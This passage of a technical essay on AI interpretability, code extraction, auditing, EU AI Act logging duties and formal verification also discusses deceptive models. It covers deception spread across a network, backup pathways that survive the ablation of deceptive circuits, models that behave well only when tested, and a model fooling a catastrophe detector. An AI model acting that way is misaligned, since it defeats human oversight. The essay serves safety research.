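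*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) takes nearly the opposite position, that neurons are good units of analysis. Researchers gave up on them largely because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Cammarata, who worked on the curve circuits in InceptionV1 and is now at the start-up Goodfire, instead blames faults in the older architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

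Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Much of the remaining mess seems to come from neurons extending their original job to related text. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

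Other researchers are less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because labelling every neuron would not explain how the neurons combine. The "diy" label doesn't specify exactly when the neuron fires, or what later layers do when it does. If Cammarata is right, the result mostly helps people read the individual parts. It would make extraction easier, since engineers would know where to start, but slightly less necessary, since people could read more of the original network without translating it.

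### Whether the symbols match the behaviour

A more basic objection is that a program's symbols need not correspond to the behaviour people care about. In the debate with Bushnaq, Segerie argued that deception could be spread so thinly through a network that no part of it is deceptive. A faithful translation would then contain no deceptive function either. The payments program is a small example, because it keeps the manager uninformed without any line about hiding things. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that a feature with a harmless description can contribute to deceptive behaviour. They add that the labels people give components partly reflect subjective choices, such as how much detail to include in an explanation.

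Plain names can mislead even in very simple models. Lipton gives the example of a formula that predicts who will catch flu. The weight on "vaccinated" might be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes age and immune problems, because frail people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill. Someone could read a positive weight correctly and still wrongly conclude that vaccination causes flu.

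Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use for bail and parole decisions. COMPAS was no more accurate at predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again than three short rules about age and past crimes. The rules don't mention race, but age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the datasets Rudin had used, so the rules could still affect racial groups differently.

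An auditor can still search code, edit it and run it again, even if it has no symbol for deception. In the payments program, the auditor needs only the symbol for telling the manager, `tell_manager`. A search for it would find one call, which requires an amount above 1,000. A list of everything that calls `send` would show that no such amount ever arrives. The auditor could then move the check into `pay`, rerun last month's payments and see which messages the manager should have received.

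Researchers can also edit networks by ablating components, but the result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that auditors could report removing the circuit for deceptive behaviour when a backup pathway now produces that behaviour. In ordinary code, a deleted function has no replacement unless somebody has written a fallback. Bushnaq says people understand a language model's algorithms once they can write a Python program that does a decent job without being trained. Segerie replied that if this is the goal, it would be easier to write the program from scratch, just as a new employee may find it easier to rewrite a confusing module than to patch it.

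Reading a rule can also reveal a problem that tests on past data would miss. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This was accurate, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. The rule would do well in a test on the hospital's records, but a doctor who could see it in the code would probably object straight away.

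Readable code lets people check what a program leaves out, which can matter as much as what it includes. According to Rudin, the proprietary scoring system COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. A judge who doesn't know might assume that the score already covers the current crime, but could check in seconds if the code were readable.

These advantages are greatest for questions about actions that code has to carry out, such as paying, deleting or sending, and much smaller when the harm lies in what a model writes. If a model drafts a message to a customer, an auditor can learn from the workflow's code who receives and approves the draft, but not whether the message is true.

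### What an audit can reach

An auditor of a compiled workflow can get an execution trace, which records the functions that ran, their order and the values they received. This is better evidence than a language model's explanation of its own decision, which may not describe the computation that produced it. If a customer disputes a payment, the auditor can run the version of the code that was in use at the time on the same inputs and reproduce the decision. If the workflow called a model, the trace must include the model's answers, because a second call might return something different.

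Version history also shows what changed between two releases of a program. An edit may be three lines long, with a reason attached. Retraining a network can change nearly every weight, and comparing the old and new files reveals almost nothing. Segerie and Gédéon's scheme relies on readable edits, since reviewers have to approve each one before the system uses it.

Testing each part separately helps to locate faults, as it did in Segerie and Gédéon's flower recogniser, although its parts were neural networks rather than code.

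Some practical evidence suggests that readable models lead to better systems. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City from messy records, including cable accounts dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the models led to much larger gains, because the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. But Rudin's case for readable models is strongest for data with meaningful columns, as in this task, and a language model's inputs don't have them.

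Short rules also need fewer inputs, so there are fewer to get wrong. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, many of which people enter by hand. If they made a mistake in 1% of entries, and the mistakes were independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake would be

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

With three inputs it would be about 3%. Even after proving that a complicated program had no bugs, an auditor would still have to worry about what people typed into it.

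An audit of the code does not reveal how the remaining learned parts work. In the insurance program by Trooskens and colleagues, a trace would show that the model recorded a patient as diabetic, but not why. The auditor could check that answer against the patient's notes, but this would not verify the process that will produce the next answer. The model's owner might also replace it with a new version without any change to the code that calls it. The workflow's version history would then not show when its behaviour changed, unless the engineers had also recorded the model's version.

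The values that parts pass to each other can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives each invoice a risk score, and the code holds any invoice that scores above 0.7. The comparison is clear, but what the score measures depends on the model's weights. The variables in Tan and colleagues' formulas for MLP blocks have the same weakness. When the value is text, a reader may overestimate how well they understand it. If one model writes a summary and another acts on it, the second may respond to a turn of phrase that a human reader would ignore. For this reason, commenters on the forums disagreed about whether natural language is a good interface, and one called it obviously leaky.

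Some behaviour arises only when the parts work together. An engineer might test `pay` by checking that the transfers add up to the right amount, and test `send` by checking that the manager gets a message when it is given 1,500. Both tests would pass. A test that runs a payment of 5,000 through the whole program and checks for a message would fail, but an engineer would have to think to write it.

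### What a match score says about rare behaviour

Suppose a network handles a million requests and reveals private data in 100 of them. An extracted program with a match accuracy of 90% gives different answers on about 100,000 of those requests. All 100 leaks could easily be among them, in which case an auditor could read the program from beginning to end and find nothing wrong. More generally, if $m$ is the match accuracy and $b$ is the share of requests on which the network misbehaves, the program can miss the misbehaviour entirely whenever

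$$b \le 1 - m$$

Here $b$ is 0.01%, so even with a match accuracy of 99.99%, the mismatches could include every leak. The score is an average over all inputs, but an auditor is usually looking for exceptions. Rudin similarly argues that if one in ten explanations of individual decisions is wrong and nobody knows which, people can't rely on any particular one.

The program could still help as a filter. If it never leaks data itself, the two will disagree whenever the network leaks data. An auditor who ran both and looked only at the disagreements would search 100,000 requests instead of a million. That is still a lot to read to find 100 leaks, but the number of disagreements falls as match accuracy improves.

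The figure also applies only to the kind of input researchers tested. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared language models with simplified versions of themselves, made for instance by keeping only the main directions in the attention heads' queries and keys. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data, but less so on unfamiliar data, such as code in a programming language the model hadn't trained on. The originals often did better on the unfamiliar data than the simplified versions did. An audit of the readable version could therefore miss abilities that the network has in unfamiliar situations.

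Even a perfect match on every test wouldn't show that the program and the network work in the same way. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. It fitted a simple model to the system's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. (Whether its scores were fair is a separate question.)

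Careful reverse-engineering doesn't fully remove the doubt either. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain small networks that had learned group operations, a type of exact mathematical rule. A 2023 explanation looked thorough, but in 2024 a second group called it incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third group found both explanations incomplete and proposed one that covered both. Since this happened with small networks and a known rule, an auditor should expect it with a language model too.

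Barez and colleagues therefore want auditors to state how much they examined. An auditor should report finding no deception circuit among, say, the 10% of components and connections with the highest attribution scores, rather than declare that the model has none. This is sensible, but the report should also name the attribution method. Li and Subramani found that two methods picked out very different components for the same task, so two auditors who each examined "the top 10%" could be looking at mostly different things. The survey similarly cautions that finding no deception circuit in a readable stand-in for a network doesn't show that the network itself has none.

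This changes if the program replaces the network. The leaks came from the network, so switching it off ends them, provided the program has no code that leaks data. The 10% of cases in which the two disagreed become changes in behaviour rather than gaps in the auditor's knowledge, and what matters is whether the new answers are better or worse. Match accuracy then roughly indicates how much will change for users, while safety depends on what the program itself does. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation of a model would make the model unnecessary, since people could use the explanation instead.

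When code replaces only part of a network, as in Hayes and colleagues' experiments, an auditor would have to check how the programs work within the system and would still lack a readable account of the rest.

### Logging and documentation under the EU AI Act

Several duties in the European Union's AI Act resemble parts of an audit. They apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. A program that decides on medical coverage for a public authority would probably count as high-risk, but an agent that edits playlists wouldn't.

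Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and the work of national authorities were delayed. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the start date of the high-risk duties moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

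| Duty for high-risk systems | Where in the Act | Whether code helps |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system's general logic, design choices, software components, tests and later changes | Article 11 and Annex IV | Yes, for the coded parts |
| Record relevant events automatically for as long as the system is in use | Article 12 | Yes, but a network can also log its inputs and outputs |
| Keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market | Article 18 | Hardly |
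| Keep the logs for at least six months | Article 19 for providers, Article 26(6) for the organisations using the system | Hardly |

Code helps most with documentation. Source files show the logic and how the components connect, normal development produces test reports, and version history records changes. But Annex IV also requires a description of how the provider developed the system and what data it used for training. If a workflow still contains a learned part, that part needs this description too, however small it is.

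The advantage of code for logging is not clear-cut. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a record of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, but not of the reasons for each decision, so a company could probably comply with an ordinary neural network and a good log. A compiled workflow can record more useful events, such as which rule denied a claim or when the program handed control to a general agent. These records would help a company investigate its own mistakes, even if the law doesn't require them.

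Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, already have to document how they trained and tested them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, another law firm's summary, confirms that the Omnibus didn't delay the duties on these models. If a workflow calls such a model, the provider's documentation covers the model in general, but not how reliably it reads a patient's notes in that workflow.

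A program with no learned parts left might fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act's introductory text excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". That exclusion would cover a program written by hand. It might not cover compiled workflows, most of which are written by a language model, or extracted programs, which get their rules from a trained network, even if their code were just as readable.

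## What testing and proving the code guarantees about the whole system

A company could document a program well enough to satisfy a regulator even if the program often makes mistakes. Readable code helps people find those mistakes, but readability alone doesn't make the program reliable. The word "reliable" can also mean at least four things.

| Property | A program that pays invoices has it if | Does code supply it by itself? |
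|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same invoice always leads to the same decision | Mostly |
| Correctness on expected inputs | Ordinary invoices get the right decision | No, the rule has to be right |
| Correctness on unusual inputs | Refunds and foreign currencies also get the right decision | No, the rule has to cover them |
| Safe failure | The program stops or asks a person when it can't cope | No, somebody has to write the check |

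Code is repeatable unless it depends on something that changes, such as the time, a random number or a website. This makes tests more informative, because a program that handles an invoice correctly once will handle that invoice correctly every time until somebody edits the code. A model that gets the same invoice right 95% of the time will probably pass a single test and then sometimes fail in use. But engineers can make a network repeatable too, if they always take its highest-scoring output and keep the arithmetic in the same order.

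Code can do better or worse than a network on unusual inputs. The extracted program for copying lists works at any length because its rule doesn't depend on length. But a payment rule that accepts only listed suppliers will reject a supplier that changes its name. A network would probably recognise the new name, but it might also accept a fraudster with a similar one.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task takes ten steps and succeeds only if every step is right. If the steps fail independently, the chance of success is the product of each step's chance of being right.

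| The ten steps | Calculation | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All learned, each right 98% of the time | $0.98^{10}$ | 82% |
| Three learned, seven replaced by exact code | $0.98^3$ | 94% |
| Three learned, seven replaced by code that is wrong 1% of the time | $0.98^3 \times 0.99^7$ | 88% |
| Three learned, seven replaced by code that is wrong 2% of the time | $0.98^{10}$ | 82% |

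The benefit therefore falls by about half if the code misses one case in a hundred, and disappears if it misses two. In the second case, the code would still take less compute and be easier to inspect, but the task would fail as often as it would without the code.

The 88% in the table assumes that the steps fail independently, which is a strong assumption. Suppose all seven coded steps assume that amounts are in euros, and 1% of invoices are in dollars. Each step is still wrong 1% of the time, but they all fail on the same invoices, so the task succeeds 93% of the time ($0.98^3 \times 0.99$) instead of 88%.

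The shared assumption causes failures when the inputs change. If the company opens an American office and a fifth of its invoices are now in dollars, all seven steps fail on that fifth and the success rate drops to 75%. Shared assumptions also make safety checks less effective. Three checks that each miss 1% of bad payments would together miss one in a million if they were independent, but one in a hundred if the same assumption makes them all miss the same payments. Learned steps can have this problem too, especially if they all call the same model.

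Tests can measure these rates, but measuring rare failures takes many tests. A step that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests in a row. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, engineers would need about three million passing tests, on inputs like those the system will receive in use.

### Proving a program correct

A proof can cover every input at once. In formal verification, someone writes the property a program should have in a formal language, and software checks a proof that the program has it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that powerful AI systems should ultimately consist of code with such proofs attached. The argument runs roughly like this:

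1. Neural networks are so useful because they are good at learning. Training can improve a network by many small adjustments to its weights, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such gradual path.
2. Once training has found a good algorithm, the network is only one way of running it. Ordinary code could run the same algorithm about as efficiently.
3. Other AI systems could therefore turn the learned algorithm into code, either by writing the code directly or by analysing the network's weights.
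4. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One proof checker has only 300 lines of Python. People could let an AI that they don't trust write both the code and the proof, as long as it doesn't write the checker.

People would still decide what the code has to satisfy, with help from AI.

The second step is the weakest because it assumes that a trained network contains an algorithm compact enough to write down. That was true of many small networks, but replacing parts of language models with code has usually made the models worse. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated. But a proof can exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one is weaker evidence of danger than their argument suggests.

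Michaud and colleagues in Tegmark's group took one program that MIPS had extracted, a binary adder, and rewrote it by hand in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They then proved that its output matches ordinary binary addition. The proof requires both inputs to have exactly 10 bits, although they describe the result as covering any binary numbers. Only about a million pairs of 10-bit inputs exist ($2^{20}$), so a laptop could have tested them all. The proof covers only the Dafny version, not the original Python or the network it came from.

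Other researchers have proved properties of networks directly. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Gross and colleagues used an account of a model's mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy for it. Hadad and colleagues found circuits that provably agree with the model over a whole region of inputs, even under some interventions. Both methods work only on small models so far. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces general-purpose proofs with certificates that a simple program can check automatically. It attaches these certificates to mechanisms extracted from a transformer's blocks.

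AI has made it much easier to write new code with proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs that provably met them. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean (a proof assistant). Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. On an older test, which supplied the program and required only the proof, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year.

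Anthropic has since published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. The work of writing proofs is becoming a weaker objection to the plan, but deciding what to prove is harder to automate.

### The gap between the proved property and the wanted one

The proof of the adder is a small example of this difficulty. A sum of two 10-bit numbers can need 11 bits, but the program returns only 10, so it returns 0 for 1,023 + 1. The proof still holds because the specification also drops the final carry. The program is therefore wrong for anyone who needs the full sum, even though it is correct as 10-bit arithmetic.

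A specification can also be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. These programs provably met their specifications but didn't always perform the original task.

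If part of the system is still learned, an engineer can prove properties that hold whatever the learned part does. In this made-up program, `model` can be any network:

```
def handle(invoice):
    if invoice.number in paid: return
    if invoice.amount <= 1000 and model(invoice) == "pay":
        transfer(invoice.amount)
        paid.add(invoice.number)
```

The engineer could prove that the program never transfers more than 1,000 for one invoice and never pays the same invoice number twice. Neither proof requires knowing anything about the network. Such proofs are probably the most useful kind for a mixed system, and they resemble the "guardrails" that Tegmark and Omohundro want around AI systems that nobody understands. But the engineer couldn't prove that the program pays only genuine invoices, because that depends on the network.

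Even the proved properties have limits. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes verification as proving a formal property of a formal model of a program in some environment. The property may differ from what we want, and the model and environment may differ from the real ones. A fraudster could change one digit of the invoice number and get paid twice for the same goods. The computer could also crash after the transfer but before it records the number, and then pay again when it restarts. The proof would not cover this case because it assumes that both lines always run.

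Professionally verified software has had similar problems. Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptography, said in February 2026 that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) then reported three bugs in Cryspen's library libcrux. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, and one was in a proof that the documentation called complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, so it had a motive to search hard for bugs.

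In *log who watches the watchers*, a programmer had an AI agent attack a compression program that came with Lean proofs. After more than 105 million runs on automatically generated inputs, the agent found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified code. It did find one in the Lean software that runs such code, and a way to disable the program through an unverified file parser. Proofs evidently help a lot with the code they cover, but attackers can still target the rest of the system.

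Proof checkers can have bugs too, so Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that even the most powerful AI couldn't fake safety by proving a false theorem depends on the checker being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a fake proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the Lean developers have since released a patch. A mathematician would be suspicious of such a short proof of a famous theorem, but might not notice the same trick in a long proof about payment software. Checking the proof with a second, independently written checker would make it much less likely that a false proof is accepted.

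### Parts that work alone and fail together

Proofs and tests usually cover one part at a time, so they can miss failures caused by interactions between parts, such as when a new part changes the inputs of the next. Suppose two learned steps are each right 98% of the time, so that the pair succeeds 96% of the time. The first step leaves doubtful amounts blank, and the second has learned to look those up. An engineer then replaces the first step with perfect code. The code never leaves blanks, so the second step stops looking anything up and its accuracy falls to 94%. The pair's success rate therefore drops from 96% to 94%.

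This is hard to avoid in a language model, where each component learned to work with the exact outputs of the others. When Tan and colleagues replaced several MLP blocks with formulas, the later formulas received inputs that the earlier ones had distorted.

Parts are easier to swap if people choose the interface. Segerie and Gédéon could replace one petal detector with another because both detected the same thing. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026) describes how Hriday Rajan's lab has split trained networks along similar lines. The lab's 2020 method makes one module for each category that a network can recognise. A network that reads handwritten digits would become ten modules, one per digit. The lab says people can reuse and swap these modules without retraining, and that the modules match the original network's accuracy.

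Later papers from the lab extended the method to convolutional networks, which process images, and to recurrent networks. In a recurrent translation model, engineers can add a language by adding a module instead of retraining the whole model. The lab also proposes repairing a network by tracing a fault to one module and replacing that module.

As with the petal detectors, each module still consists of learned weights. The method also depends on dividing the network by its final answers, which have known meanings. A part in the middle of a language model has no such obvious boundary. Even modules divided by final answers can cause errors when they come from different networks. Suppose a system picks the digit whose module gives the highest score. If the module for 3 comes from a network that tends to give high scores, the system will read too many unclear digits as 3, although each module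 worked well in its original network.

A correct part can also fail because something calls it in the wrong situation. Dafny would reject any Dafny code that might give the proved adder inputs of the wrong length, but the original Python program doesn't check the length. If another program gave it two 8-bit numbers, it would crash, which would at least reveal the problem. If the numbers had 12 bits, it would silently ignore the two highest bits of each, so 3,000 plus 1 would come out as 953.

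The same kind of mistake destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, despite what Bursuc and colleagues call major testing efforts. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, and a number that had always stayed small enough on Ariane 4's flight path became too large for the software on Ariane 5's.

Engineers can often turn a silent failure into a safe one by checking the inputs. One line in the adder could reject anything that isn't 10 bits long. But code mostly checks the form of an input, and an orchestrating layer's mistakes are often about meaning. If the layer calls a refund function when the customer wanted an exchange, the order number and amount may still be valid. Detecting the mistake would require the function to interpret the request, which is why the engineers gave that job to a learned part.

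### Estimating behaviour without a readable program

A proof that holds whatever the learned part does can't show how often the learned part will do something harmful. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate this from a network's weights, without first turning the network into readable code. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the aim. Let $M$ be the model, $D$ the distribution of its inputs, and $C$ a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. The probability of a catastrophe is then

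$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x))\right]$$

People usually estimate the probability of a catastrophe by running the model on many inputs and counting the catastrophes, but this hardly works for very rare events. Knowing the model's structure can help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$, so estimating it by counting would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million runs in total.

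The independence assumption matters even more here than in the ten-step task. If a single hidden cause produces all three conditions, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. ARC expects that whenever an independence assumption fails, there will be a structural reason that researchers could add to the calculation. This expectation is a conjecture, so the estimates are weaker than proofs.

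ARC doesn't expect people to understand these structures. An explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, because only an algorithm has to use it. ARC therefore gives up the easier auditing that the code proposal promises, but its approach doesn't depend on there being a short program.

The algorithm also must not assume that a model's untested behaviour resembles its tested behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's kind of estimator would count only those 100 inputs as 1 and keep its estimate of the average over all possible inputs close to 0, unless someone gave it a structural reason to raise that estimate. The rule is meant for models that behave well only when someone is testing them, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

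The clearest success so far is on networks that have learned nothing. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied MLPs with random weights and random inputs. They start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate from the weights how its mean, its correlations and some more complicated statistics change from layer to layer. They never run the network. For a network with $n$ neurons per layer and a small target error $\varepsilon$, the time needed grows as

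$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ for their best method, and } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ for sampling,}$$

if the number of layers stays fixed. So their method wins once the layers are wide enough.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases, the method matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised it for real hardware. It did especially well on rare events. Sampling with $N$ runs is almost useless for probabilities far below $1/N$. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the method sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$.

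The method doesn't yet work on trained networks, where the complicated statistics it ignores can become important. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record structure as training creates it and pass this to the estimator. It has made partial progress on two-layer networks with only one trained layer. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's overview, says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

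Harmless parts can still combine into a deceptive model, so ARC tries to divide the calculation into pieces that are simple and independent of each other. ARC's approach also has a specification gap, because its estimates cover only what the detector classifies as a catastrophe. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector might learn to fool it.

Paul Christiano, who recently returned to lead ARC, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To show how far there is to go, he points out in *Returning to ARC* that anyone can generate maths problems and count how many OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can yet predict that number by analysing how the model works.
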